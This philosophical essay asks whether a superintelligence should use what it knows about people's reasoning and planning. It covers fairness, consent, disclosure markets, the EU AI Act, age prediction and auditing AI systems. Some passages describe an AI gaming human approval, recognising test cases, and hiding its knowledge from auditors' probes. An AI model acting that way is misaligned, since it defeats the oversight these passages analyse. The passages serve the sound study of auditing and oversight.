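One candidate is the value of her word. Pettit distinguishes reporting an intention from avowing it and from pledging it. If Lena merely reports that she seems to intend to come on Saturday, as an outsider might, she can later say that the signs misled her. If she avows the intention, she gives up that excuse but can still say that she changed her mind. If she promises to come, she gives up both excuses. Each step puts more of her reputation at risk, which gives others more reason to rely on her. An observer that could read her intentions wouldn't need her reputation as a guarantee. But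 promising might raise the chance that she comes from 60 to 85 per cent, because she wants to be someone whose word is good. The observer would have to include the promise in its forecast.

It could also hold her to the promise. A bus company may know that three passengers in a hundred won't pay, and perhaps even which three, and still demand the fare from them. Someone can predict that a person will do wrong and still hold her to a higher standard. Pettit thinks that blaming people can be a way of respecting them, and that it is disrespectful to treat someone as not worth criticising. An observer that foresaw every lapse would be tempted to treat her this way, since nothing she did would surprise it. But its criticism could still be worth making if she could see the point of it.

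The harder loss concerns what Lena can contribute to the conversation. In a conversation, each person is supposed to be able to tell the other something new, object, and change the other's mind. Lena can't tell the observer anything about herself that it doesn't know, and it has probably anticipated her objections. If one of them was good, it might already have changed its plans, so her reasons would have had their effect without her giving them. The observer could still wait for her to object before changing the plan, as parents who already know what a child did may wait for the child to own up.

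## What would people lose if a superintelligence refused to look?

Many people want others to use what they know about them. A patient who tells her doctor that she can't keep track of four kinds of tablet hopes for a simpler prescription, and she would be annoyed to get the same leaflet as everyone else. If a superintelligence ignored how well each person reasons and plans, people who struggle with either would lose help it could easily give them.

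### The same for everyone, or fitted to one person

Bridget and Owen are self-employed plasterers. Each earns 24,000 pounds a year and owes 2,400 in tax every January. Owen puts 200 pounds aside each month. Bridget means to but never does, so every January she borrows the 2,400 pounds for a year at 25 per cent interest, which costs her 600 pounds. She runs a business and answers for her work, so she is clearly above the threshold. But she plans badly, and planning is one of her agential capacities.

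The government could give them both 300 pounds. Or it could look at how each of them plans and arrange for 200 pounds to leave Bridget's account every month, at an administrative cost of perhaps 50 pounds.

| Policy | Owen | Bridget | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | −600 | 0 |
| 300 pounds each | +300 | −300 | 600 |
| Monthly transfers for Bridget | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The grant costs twelve times as much and leaves Bridget 600 pounds behind Owen, exactly where she started.

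A better uniform policy would hold back a tenth of every self-employed person's income for tax, as many countries already do with wages. This would solve Bridget's problem without anybody knowing she had it, so it would pass Carter's test for policies that respect opacity. Owen would lose the interest on his savings, about 35 pounds a year at 3 per cent.

But uniform policies work best for common problems. Bridget also takes on too many jobs after a quiet month, and she believes customers who promise to pay later. Other people have other weaknesses. If the government imposed one such safeguard for each of twenty weaknesses, at 35 pounds each, Owen would lose 700 pounds a year to protections he doesn't need, which is more than Bridget's loan costs her. A superintelligence that used what it knew could ring Bridget the week she was about to overbook herself. So the people with the most unusual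 difficulties would lose the most if it refused.

Explanations would also be less well suited to each reader. A guide to pensions written for the average reader will lose some people and bore others. A superintelligence that disregarded how well each reader follows an argument could still offer a simpler version to anyone who asked, but some readers wouldn't realise that they had misunderstood the first one.

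### Judging everyone by a normal agent

An observer that doesn't look inside people also has to judge them without knowing how hard they found it to do the right thing. Carter thinks a society can still hold people responsible for their choices by asking what a normal agent could have done in their situation. In his 2011 paper, he concedes that this treats some people more harshly, and others more leniently, than a fully informed judgement would.

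Suppose filing a tax return on time takes a typical person three hours of effort, but takes Owen one hour and Bridget nine. Both miss the deadline and pay the same fine of 100 pounds, even though Owen only needed to give up an hour of television and Bridget needed to make an effort that few people ever have to make over a form.

Courts have long judged people in this way. In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. When people warned him that it might catch fire, he said he would chance it. It caught fire and burned the cottages down. His lawyers argued that he had acted on his best judgment and wasn't to blame for lacking better. The court held him to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence, partly because a standard based on each person's own judgment would vary as much as the length of people's feet.

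A superintelligence could measure each person's judgment, so the difficulty of measuring it would no longer be a reason to hold everyone to the same standard. But the neighbour would still lose his cottages whether the man was careless or merely foolish, and somebody would have to pay for them. This second reason is weaker for a late tax return, which hardly harms anyone. Carter's reason applies to both cases, since a lower standard for Bridget would depend on an assessment of how well she plans. She might also dislike being excused. Bennett thinks that holding people to what anyone at the threshold could manage is part of treating them as equals, and a standing exemption would mean that the tax office had given up expecting it of her.

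Bridget would probably prefer a reminder before the deadline to an excuse after it. The rule and the fine could then stay the same for everybody. But if the superintelligence reminded only the people who needed reminding, it would still be acting on its assessment of them.

### Carter and the capability approach

Sen's objection to equal resources, that people differ in what they can do with them, fits Bridget well. Other capability theorists would also have reason to notice how she plans. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities that governments should secure includes practical reason, which covers being able to think critically about planning one's own life. In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argues that a society should guarantee everyone the capabilities they need to live together as equal citizens, including the ability to deliberate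 about means and ends.

In his interview with Costella, Carter asks why anybody should equalise people's ability to turn resources into good lives if, as Sen observes, people are naturally unequal in it. Aristotle also thought that people had unequal natural capabilities, but he didn't propose to equalise them, and Carter wonders whether Aristotle was therefore more consistent than Sen. To justify equalising anything, Sen needs some way in which people are already equal. If opacity respect supplies that equality, officials are not allowed to measure the capabilities Sen wants to equalise.

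In the 2021 interview, Carter said he didn't know of any capability theorist who had answered this. He thought many of them might not need to, because they now want everyone to have enough of each capability rather than the same amount. A theory that doesn't aim at equality needn't explain what makes people equals. But he added that this reasoning might fail for theorists who justify guaranteeing enough as something free and equal people would agree to, since they still assume that people are equals.

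The escape works in fewer cases than it seems to, for a reason Carter doesn't give. Suppose the threshold for being a moral agent is 0.5, a capability theorist thinks that 0.7 is enough planning ability for a decent life, and Bridget is at 0.6. The theorist can't find out that Bridget needs help without measuring her, even though Bridget is above the threshold for moral agency. The theorist presumably also thinks that Bridget and Owen should have one vote each, so she needs a reason why the state may use the measurement when it offers help but not when it counts votes.

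She could say that voting and getting help are different relations, and that Carter requires opacity only in some relations. The disagreement is then about whether a government that helps its citizens plan is more like a doctor or an election official. Carter's case for the comparison with an election official is strongest when the government acts without being asked.

### Help that nobody else hears about

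Many objections to tailored help are about what claimants have to go through to get it. In "Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos" (1998), the philosopher Jonathan Wolff considers a welfare system that pays people who can't find work but not people who don't want it. When jobs are plentiful, a man who has failed to get one must persuade an official that he has no talents anybody would pay for, and he may have to admit this to himself for the first time as he says it. Wolff calls this shameful revelation, and thinks it can make a system disrespectful even if it distributes money fairly.

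Anderson makes a similar point by imagining the letters a government board would send with its compensation payments. In one, the board explains to the untalented that other people place little value on what they can produce.

A superintelligence could avoid all this. It wouldn't need to interview Bridget, because it would already know how she plans. It could ring her before a busy month, and her customers, her neighbours and the tax office would never learn why. She wouldn't have to confess anything, because there would be no form to fill in and no letter.

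Carter's objection would survive, because he distinguishes humiliating people from disrespecting them. A man who loses at chess to his eight-year-old niece in front of the whole family may feel humiliated, but she hasn't disrespected him. Carter also discusses the "tolerant racist" with Costella. Suppose this man thinks his neighbours have inferior minds, but he leaves them alone and is always polite to them. They may never feel humiliated, but Carter still thinks his toleration is disrespectful if it takes that low opinion of their basic capacities into account, because it denies the equality that makes toleration a democratic virtue.

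So if the superintelligence rings Bridget because she plans badly, Carter can say that it disrespects her, however discreet it is. But it is hard to say what she has lost. Unlike the racist's opinion, which is false and contemptuous, the superintelligence's is true and comes with an offer of help. Outward dignity concerns how a person appears to an observer, but only the superintelligence sees Bridget as a bad planner, and it would see her that way even if it never rang. If it refused to help, she would lose 600 pounds a year and be no more opaque.

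Bennett might say that Bridget isn't the only one who loses, because he thinks a democracy damages relations among its citizens when it acts on such knowledge, even in secret. This argument is persuasive for a compulsory drug, but much less so for a phone call that Bridget is free to ignore.

The more the superintelligence hides to spare Bridget's feelings, the less say she has over its help. If she thinks it rings everybody, she doesn't know the help was fitted to her, so she can't turn it down for that reason. If she asks why it rang, it must either lie or tell her what it thinks of her planning. It could avoid this by asking her beforehand whether she wanted this sort of help.

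### Letting someone in

One reason doctors, teachers and friends may look inside people, according to Bennett, is that people let them. He borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's comparison of people to swimmers in separate lanes, each responsible mainly for herself. A swimmer can keep others out of her lane or invite a coach in. With her full and free consent, scrutiny that would be intrusive from a stranger may be deeply rewarding. Bennett suggests that this might even apply to some court cases, since a defendant who pleads that he lost control of himself has, in a way, invited the court to examine how much control he had.

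Consent would work slightly differently with a superintelligence. Bridget can't invite it to find out how she plans, because it already knows, but she can permit it to use that knowledge within limits. She might let it take her bad planning into account when it helps with her taxes and diary but not when it recommends books, and only until she tells it to stop.

She also has to know there is something worth agreeing to. If the superintelligence made the offer only to bad planners, the offer would be one of Anderson's letters. It could make the same offer to everyone, but bad planners are probably more likely to put off replying. Suppose 20 people in every 100 plan as badly as Bridget, and only 6 of the 20 get round to accepting. The other 14 are no better off than if the superintelligence had refused to help anybody. It could ask everyone again each year. It could also make help the default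 and let people switch it off, but it would then help some people who would have refused if they had thought about it.

Friends and relatives often don't ask permission. If Bridget's sister noticed the loans, she might go through the receipts whether Bridget liked it or not. Another of Bennett's explanations allows for this. He suggests that family members may have a duty to support one another's agential capacities even without consent, since people could hardly stay independent if they had nobody to depend on. The same might be true of some friendships that people drift into without agreeing to them.

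Talking with Bridget every day for years may not be enough for a superintelligence to qualify. She may have kept talking to it because it did her accounts better than anything else did, and that isn't much evidence that she wanted a sister. Bennett leaves open whether consent to a relationship can be tacit. Because a superintelligence would have so much power over people, it seems safer to require that they say yes, and that they can say no without suffering for it.

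Bennett notes that even a voluntary scheme of drugs for offenders might penalize those who refuse, for example with a longer time in prison or the loss of parole. An offender who must choose between the drug and another two years in prison can't easily give the free consent that Bennett has in mind. The state set those penalties, so it could at least abolish them. But refusing can also leave people worse off when nobody has set a penalty.

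### Ten people and a lender

Around 1980, economists worked out how this happens. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet 2011) retells an example by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart. A buyer is considering a sealed crate that holds up to 100 oranges. She can't open it before she pays, because the fruit would rot on the way. Sellers needn't say how many oranges there are, but they face stiff penalties for lying, and she can count them on delivery. A seller with 100 will say so, because otherwise the buyer would assume there were fewer and offer less. She can then infer that a silent seller has at most 99, so the seller with 99 speaks up too, and so on down to the seller with one. Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published general versions of the argument in 1981. The economist Robert Frank calls the result the full disclosure principle: if some people gain by revealing a good trait, others will have to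 reveal their worse ones.

We can apply this to agential capacities such as planning. Suppose ten people have planning scores from 1 to 10, one person at each score. Each wants a loan, and a lender will lend £1,000 for every point it expects the borrower to have. The lender knows the scores run from 1 to 10, but not who has which. A superintelligence knows all the scores, and will certify someone's score to the lender if, and only if, that person asks.

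At first everybody keeps quiet. The average score is 5.5, so each can borrow 5,500 pounds. The person who scores 6 would get 6,000 by disclosing, and those above her would gain more, so these five disclose. The lender now knows that the silent people score between 1 and 5, so it lowers its offer to them.

| Still silent | Their average | Loan if silent | Who then gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
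| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 5,500 | 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 3,000 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 2,000 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1,500 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | nobody |

The last person never discloses anything, but the lender knows her score as surely as if she had. Together, the ten still borrow 55,000 pounds. The five best planners have gained 12,500 pounds in total, and the other five have lost the same amount.

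Everyone had the right to refuse, and nobody threatened anybody. But the person who scores 3 could borrow 5,500 pounds while all ten were silent, and now she can borrow 3,000 if she discloses her score and 2,000 if she doesn't. Her consent is voluntary in the sense that she picked the better option. It is probably not the full and free consent that Bennett had in mind, since other people's consent has removed the option she wanted. As Peppet says of personal information generally, giving people control over it can destroy their privacy, because others will then ask them to disclose it.

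The process can stop early if people dislike disclosing. Suppose each of them minds it as much as losing c points. If the people still silent score from 1 to k, their average is (k + 1)/2, and the best of them gains by disclosing only if

k − c > (k + 1)/2, which means k > 2c + 1.

If disclosure feels as bad as losing one point, the process stops at k = 3, and the three worst planners keep some privacy because they can't be told apart. If it feels as bad as losing two points, the process stops at k = 5. For all ten to stay silent, disclosure would have to feel as bad to each of them as losing 4.5 points, or 4,500 pounds. So a moderate dislike of exposure protects only the lower scorers, and everyone still knows they belong to the weak group.

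Something like this was already happening in ordinary markets when Peppet wrote. An American insurer offered drivers up to 25 per cent off if they let it monitor their driving, and Peppet asks how soon refusing the monitor will amount to admitting that you drive badly. A company installing iris scanners in León, Mexico, expected everyone to join eventually, because opting out would attract more suspicion than taking part. According to a Jotwell review of Peppet's article, people used to fear secret watchers with files of incriminating facts, and may now worry about not measuring up when their rivals reveal something better.

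If a superintelligence gave more support to people with lower scores, and people had to reveal their scores to get the right amount, the order of disclosure would reverse, and the worst planners would come forward first. Silence would be evidence of a high score, which few people would find embarrassing. The person who scores 3 would then want her helper to use her score and her lender never to hear of it. She can have both only if information she shares for one purpose isn't used for another. Even the fact that she had signed up for help might reveal that she plans badly. Peppet describes an insurer that gave a discount to families who let a device report a teenager's driving to the parents. The insurer never saw the reports, but it took the family's willingness as a good sign. A lender might similarly count it against someone that she was willing to have help with planning.

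### Rules about silence

If the superintelligence refused to certify anyone's score, all ten borrowers could claim to score 10, and the lender would have no reason to believe any of them. This would protect the low scorers only until another system was willing to certify people. Many high scorers would use a rival that could read people nearly as well.

A ban on forced disclosure would not help the ten, because nobody forced them. Peppet notes that several American states had barred employers from requiring workers to have tracking chips implanted under the skin, but none had barred workers from agreeing to it. A ban on asking would also fail, because the person who scores 10 will volunteer the score.

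A ban on drawing conclusions from refusal does better. The lender would have to keep offering 5,500 pounds to anyone who stayed silent, no matter who else had disclosed. People who score 6 or more would still disclose because they would gain from it, but the other five would have no reason to. The lender would then lend 67,500 pounds instead of 55,000, so it would probably try to recover the difference by worsening its terms for everyone, and it would have a strong motive to break the rule. The rule protects the low scorers' loans better than their opacity, because anyone could work out that the five silent borrowers score 5 or less.

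To keep all ten opaque, a law would have to stop the lender from using scores, even when people offered them. Each person could then borrow 5,500 pounds, and none would gain by disclosing. The person who scores 10 could fairly complain that her good planning would otherwise have let her borrow 4,500 pounds more. Peppet says that limiting the use of information like this raises problems of paternalism, and the law does prevent her from benefiting from a fact about herself that she is happy to share. Without such a law, the person who scores 3 could still stay silent, but her right to do so would lose most of its value.

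The ban could apply to lenders but not to helpers. Bridget could then let the superintelligence ring her before a busy month without risking a higher interest rate on her next loan. If the same superintelligence also worked for the lender, she would have to trust it to use her score for those calls but ignore it when setting her rate.

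## How could restraint be built in and checked?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act (2024) bans certain uses of AI, and three of its bans concern judgements about what a person is like or how she feels. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

The EU AI Act bans using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment relies solely on profiling her or on her personality traits. The Act's preamble gives examples of such information, including how much debt she has and what type of car she drives. AI may still support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already relies on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime. According to the law firm Freshfields, the aim is to judge people on their actual behaviour.

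Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre can't install software that detects boredom in its employees' voices, though a school could probably use something similar in an autistic pupil's therapy.

The ban on social scoring covers systems that evaluate people over time from their social behaviour or personal characteristics, including inferred or predicted ones. Such a score is illegal if it leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to where the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. This ban mostly restricts how information about people is used, while the ban on inferring emotions restricts obtaining it in the first place. The ban on crime prediction also restricts inference, but only for one particular purpose.

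According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the European Commission's original proposal included a ban on some social scoring but neither of the other two bans. That ban covered only scoring by or for public authorities, whereas the final one also covers companies. The change resembles a move from Carter's state-only account of opacity respect to his twofold account, on which private parties also have duties.

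Breaking these bans can cost a company up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines have been possible since August 2025, but many governments were slow to appoint the authorities that impose them, and there have been few public cases. The best-known penalty for reading emotions came under older law in 2022, when the Hungarian data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints, then roughly 650,000 euros, for using software that judged how callers felt and ranked them for a call back.

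None of the three bans protects agential capacities as such. The Act lets employers use AI to test how well applicants reason, though it regulates this as high-risk. It also bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Bridget, the plasterer who can't plan for her tax bill, might not fit any of these categories.

The bans also work better for systems built to read people than for systems that learn about people while doing something else. The Commission's guidelines limit the emotion ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it would not cover an assistant that inferred from the wording of an employee's emails that he was miserable. A superintelligence could therefore obey the Act fairly easily and still infer how well everyone in Europe reasons.

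### Looking only for the threshold

Carter has to allow a small look inside people to check that they are above the threshold. OpenAI has built a system that tries to answer a similar yes-or-no question about ChatGPT users. As OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains, a model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. Its inputs include how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics they talk about.

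ChatGPT restricts content such as violent role play and encouragement of unhealthy dieting for users its model classifies as under 18. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI began moving every under-18 user it could detect to a separate version, in which the chatbot uses no romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

In one respect this is close to what Carter wants. OpenAI justifies the restrictions by pointing to research on how teenagers differ from adults in impulse control, emotional regulation, and sense of risk. These are agential capacities or something close to them, but the system isn't supposed to measure them in anyone. A cautious 17-year-old gets the restrictions and a reckless 40-year-old doesn't. Adulthood is treated as a range property, so all adults get the same chatbot.

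The system handles doubt in a way that is less like Carter's picture. Rawls would presume that people are above the threshold, but OpenAI defaults to the restricted version when it isn't confident about someone's age. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers, and that the model flags 90 of them along with 5 per cent of the 900 adults, or 45 people. A third of the 135 flagged accounts would then belong to adults. OpenAI could reasonably reply that denying an adult a violent story does much less harm than giving one to a child.

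Some adults have objected all the same. In January 2026, TechRadar's *Il rilevamento dell'età di ChatGPT fa cilecca* reported that ChatGPT had placed paying adult subscribers in its teenage version. Many of them objected less to the extra step of proving their age than to being misjudged by a chatbot and having to hand over more personal data to correct it.

They can correct it by sending a selfie or an identity document to a company called Persona, which deletes it within seven days and gives OpenAI only the age information it needs. OpenAI then stops predicting their age. A passport shows who a user is but not how she talks or thinks. With age prediction she doesn't have to send a document, but OpenAI keeps examining her behaviour. Someone who cares mainly about privacy might therefore prefer the prediction, while someone who cares mainly about opacity would do better to send the passport.

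Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* complains that the model analyses how people use ChatGPT and collects ever more data. OpenAI says it uses what it learns to improve the model. A light check, in Carter's sense, should presumably examine little as well as report little. A doorman who chats with each guest for twenty minutes may report only "yes" or "no", but he learns much more than one who glances at a driving licence. TechRadar adds that the system sometimes analyses language. If adults who wrote less maturely were flagged more often, their abilities would affect how the chatbot treated them, even though nobody had meant to measure them.

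### A password for thoughts

Brain implants raise the same problem more literally, and one research team has tried putting a lock on them. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, by Erin Kunz, Frank Willett and colleagues, appeared in *Cell* in August 2025. The four participants had severe paralysis and tiny electrodes implanted in the part of the brain that controls movement. Such implants usually decode the movements a person attempts when trying to speak, and attempting them is tiring. The team found that imagining the words produces a similar but weaker pattern. Their decoder, choosing from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, got up to 74 per cent of the words in imagined sentences right.

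The decoder could also pick up words that no one had asked the participants to imagine. When they counted pink circles on a screen, it detected some of the numbers in their heads. It mostly produced nonsense from freer thoughts, such as answers to open questions. But a person who relies on an implant to talk wouldn't want it to read even her counting aloud.

The team tested two remedies. For people who attempt the movements of speech, they trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. For people who prefer to imagine their words, they had the decoder ignore everything until the user thought of a password, "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98 per cent of the time.

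The password lets the user control what the implant outputs, but the implant has to process her inner speech all day to detect the password. This design meets the duties not to use or disclose her private thoughts, much as a discreet secretary might while opening all the post. Training the decoder to treat inner speech as silence is closer to not looking, although the electrodes still record the same signals, and somebody with the recordings could train a different decoder.

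The lock also works only because a single device sits between the woman's thoughts and everyone else. If a superintelligence estimated Idris's judgment from his emails, there would be no device to lock. He could still tell it when it may use the estimate, but that is ordinary consent, and it depends on the superintelligence honoring the agreement.

### Machines that don't model people

A more drastic approach is to build powerful AI that knows as little as possible about human beings. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that this would be safer, other things being equal, and that their field, AI safety, had neglected it. Most plans for safe AI assume that the system will learn what people want, which requires it to model them.

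In Kumar and Garrabrant's main example, an AI designs a public transport system for a new city. Its designers test it on imaginary cities, and the results look sensible and come with persuasive arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think these results deserve more trust if the AI has no model of human beings. An AI with one may have found designs that people approve of rather than good designs, and the designers can't easily tell, because they are using their own approval as the check.

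Suppose the AI considers 100 designs, of which 10 are good. The city's panel would approve all 10 good designs and 5 of the bad ones. An AI that understood the panel perfectly and cared only about approval could always submit one of those 15. If it picked among them at random, a third of its approved designs would be bad. An AI that knew only engineering might submit a good design half the time, but the panel would reject 17 out of every 18 of its bad ones, so about 95 per cent of its approved designs would be good. The less capable AI would end up building better railways, because the panel could still catch most of its bad designs.

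Kumar and Garrabrant's other reasons include the worry about mind crime. They also argue that because people pursue goals, a system that models them is more likely to contain parts that pursue goals of their own.

None of these reasons is about respect. An AI without human models would leave people opaque the way a vending machine does, because it has no understanding of them to hold back. That could be enough for a system that designs bridges or searches for mathematical proofs. But it couldn't ring Bridget before a busy month or explain a pension to someone who had misunderstood the leaflet, and it would struggle to understand a vaguely worded request. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that human models are useful and that a system may acquire them without anyone intending it. Chatbots learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they already contain human models. Removing them all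 from a superintelligence that had learned the same way would be much harder than never putting them in.

### Counting what leaks out

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, suggested a mathematical way to describe the line between a person and everything else. In a series of posts called *«Boundaries»* (2022), he argues that theories of rational choice focus too much on what agents want and too little on where one agent ends and another begins. Cell membranes, garden fences and national borders are all boundaries in his sense. He thinks respecting them could help very different kinds of agents get along.

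Critch divides the world at each moment t into four parts. For a person, V is what goes on inside her, and he calls it the viscera. A is her active boundary, the parts through which she affects the world, such as her voice and hands. P is her passive boundary, through which the world affects her, such as her eyes and ears. E is the environment, meaning everything else, including anybody observing her. Information leaks out of her to the extent that

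Exfil = Agg over t of I((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

is greater than zero. The letter I stands for conditional mutual information, measured in bits. It says how much the things before the semicolon would tell you about the thing after it if you already knew everything to the right of the bar. So the formula asks how much the outside world in the next moment reveals about what is inside her now, beyond what her own actions and the present state of the world already reveal. "Agg" means that we combine the amounts from all the moments, for example by adding them. A matching formula measures what gets into her without passing through her senses.

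Suppose Lena has decided whether to take a job, and outsiders think yes and no are equally likely. Her decision then contains one bit of information. If a scanner reads it perfectly from her brain, one bit leaks. If the scanner is right nine times out of ten, about 0.53 bits leak. If she tells a friend, nothing leaks in Critch's sense, even though the friend now knows, because the information went through her voice.

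That seems right for Lena, but it makes the measure a poor guide to opacity. Suppose a superintelligence listened to Lena for a year and worked out how good her judgment was from what she said. Its estimate would depend only on her actions and what it already knew, both of which the formula conditions on, so the measured leak would be zero. The leak would also be zero if the superintelligence knew everything about her from the start, because there would be nothing left to leak. A nurse's thermometer, however, gives a positive number, because the patient hasn't told the nurse her temperature. The formula detects intrusion but not the conclusions that people or machines draw from what someone openly reveals.

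We could apply the idea to how information is used instead of who can access it, though this goes beyond what Critch proposed. Let D be a decision about someone above the threshold, C her agential capacity, and Z everything that may properly count. The earlier test for not using what one knows would become I(D ; C | Z) = 0. Suppose two people have waited equally long for a stall. If the council always gives it to the abler one, anyone who learns who got the stall also learns who is abler. That is one bit of information if each was equally likely to be the abler one. If the council tosses a coin instead, the result gives no information about who is abler.

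### Custom among the powerful

Iain M. Banks's novel *Excession* (1996) imagines a society, the Culture, in which artificial intelligences called Minds run starships and look after billions of people. A Mind could easily read a human brain from a distance, but almost none of them do, because other Minds find it disgusting. The exception is a ship called the *Grey Area*, which reads the memories of people it suspects of atrocities. The other ships call it by an obscene nickname instead of its chosen name and mostly avoid it, but no court tries it and nobody takes away its powers.

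The *Grey Area* has a respectable motive, and at least one of the people whose minds it enters did help commit a genocide, but the other Minds still disapprove. They seem to treat the rule against reading minds as an exclusionary reason.

The Minds' taboo sets about the same limit as Critch's formula. The Minds talk with people all day, arrange their holidays and know them extremely well, and refrain only from looking inside their brains. A human in the Culture would be highly legible to any Mind that took an interest in her, and the Mind could tell how well she reasoned.

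Custom restrains the Minds because there are many of them, they can find out what one another do, and they care about one another's opinion. The humans couldn't enforce the taboo themselves. A single superintelligence would have no peers to shun it. Several might develop such a custom, but they might equally develop the opposite one, as rival companies do when each starts collecting customers' data because the others have. To rely on custom, people would need several such systems, with different owners and some reason to report each other.

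### Looking inside the observer

Whether restraint comes from law, design or custom, people need some way to tell whether a superintelligence is keeping to it. The simplest way is to check whether its decisions vary with people's capacities, but auditors would need to know those capacities. They would have to test Idris and Nora, or ask the superintelligence for their scores, which is what opacity respect was supposed to prevent. Auditors could use invented applicants instead, but the superintelligence might recognise that they aren't real.

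Auditors could learn more by looking inside the machine. Today's AI systems are neural networks, which pass very large sets of numbers, called activations, from one layer of calculation to the next. Researchers can record these activations and train a simple program to guess something from them, such as whether an applicant reasons well. If the program guesses accurately, the activations contain that information.

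This doesn't show that the machine uses it, but researchers can test that by changing the activations to what they would be for a better reasoner, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the decision changes. This applies the test of whether treatment stays the same when only capacity changes inside the machine itself. Auditors can also run it afterwards on a recorded decision, so the machine can't pass by behaving well only when it suspects a test. If the machine used people's capacities in one decision in 1,000, auditors who checked 3,000 decisions at random would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once.

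The method can fail if the information is present in several places, because changing one copy leaves the others to influence the decision. A superintelligence that knew how the auditors worked might also be able to represent what it knew in a form that their programs couldn't find. And auditors inspecting the machine may learn Idris's score themselves, so their tools would need to report only whether the score made a difference, not what it was.

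If engineers separate the part of a superintelligence that holds knowledge about people from the part that makes decisions about them, auditors can read the short forms that pass between the two without interpreting either part's reasoning. They would still have to check that the forms are the only connection. This reduces how deeply people have to inspect the system, but it is hard to see how they could trust it with no inspection at all.

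### If the observer were a person

People might then have to examine the superintelligence's mind in the way they don't want it to examine theirs. This would matter only if the superintelligence were more than a tool. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that an AI system could in principle be a person even if it felt nothing. They rely on Rawls's two requirements for being a moral person, a sense of justice and a conception of one's own good, and think an AI could have the capacity for both without being conscious.

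Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject the further condition that a person must be able to feel, which many people would want to add. Part of their reason is one they share with Carter. They argue that making people take a test of their sense of justice before they could vote would be an insult, even though nearly everyone would pass. They think it would be just as insulting to test whether an AI that reasoned and behaved like a person really had feelings, and that we should presume it to be an equal instead. A liberal state doesn't measure how strongly its citizens feel about the goods they receive, and in their view it likewise shouldn't ask whether a candidate for citizenship feels anything.

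They don't believe any current AI is a person, and they think an AI would probably become one only if its designers deliberately aimed for that. They want researchers to measure how close AI systems are getting to personhood. They see no conflict here, because finding out whether a system has these capacities is different from making it prove that it does before anyone will respect it.

They object to inspection as an entrance exam, but inspection for safety has a different purpose. An auditor who asks whether a superintelligence used Idris's score is asking what it did and why, not how well it reasons. Bennett thinks a court can ask the same about a defendant without disrespect.

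The superintelligence's power is a further reason to inspect it. Carter thinks the state should treat its citizens as opaque, but nobody thinks citizens should treat the state that way. They read the government's accounts and demand its files. A superintelligence that allocated flats and market stalls would be in the government's position. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that Rawls's theory assumes people are similar enough in power that no one can dominate the rest, and they doubt that this would be true of artificial persons, which might copy themselves at will. They conclude that such persons would have valid claims, but not necessarily the same claims as humans. A claim to go unexamined while controlling other people's lives may well be one that artificial persons would lack.

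On the other hand, a government minister also has power, and parliament checks whether she is keeping her promises by reading her letters and questioning her, not by scanning her brain. An audit of a superintelligence's activations could expose everything it considered, including ideas it rejected at once. Altering those activations to see what it will do is more like giving an offender a drug than asking him a question. If the superintelligence were a person, doing this 3,000 times would need a very good justification.

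I don't think the comparison with the minister is strong enough to rule out inspection. Voters can remove her, her colleagues are about as clever as she is, and they have known people like her all their lives. People would have none of these safeguards with a superintelligence. But the comparison suggests limits on inspection. Auditors could ask only about decisions that affect people, use tools that return yes or no, experiment on no more recorded decisions than they need, and leave the rest of the superintelligence's thinking alone.

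Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) would make this easier. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, they treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies confer for practical reasons and can take apart. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it has caused, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, but neither has the right to vote. On this view, an AI could have the right to make contracts without a right to remain unread. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar disagree, arguing that if something has the properties that make humans worthy of respect, we can't choose whether to respect it.

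The superintelligence might agree to inspection. If it wanted people's trust, it would have good reason to agree, and refusing would count against it, as silence counted against the ten borrowers. But its builders could have designed it to agree, so its consent would be weaker evidence than a human being's.

Developers could avoid much of the difficulty by not building a person for this job, though that may have a drawback. If designers give a machine no way to use Idris's score, it needs no sense of justice to ignore the score, and auditors can inspect its inner workings with a clear conscience. But a machine that could use the score, and ignores it because it recognises Idris's claim to equal treatment, already has something like a sense of justice. The more its restraint resembled respect, the stronger its own claim to be treated as opaque would be.
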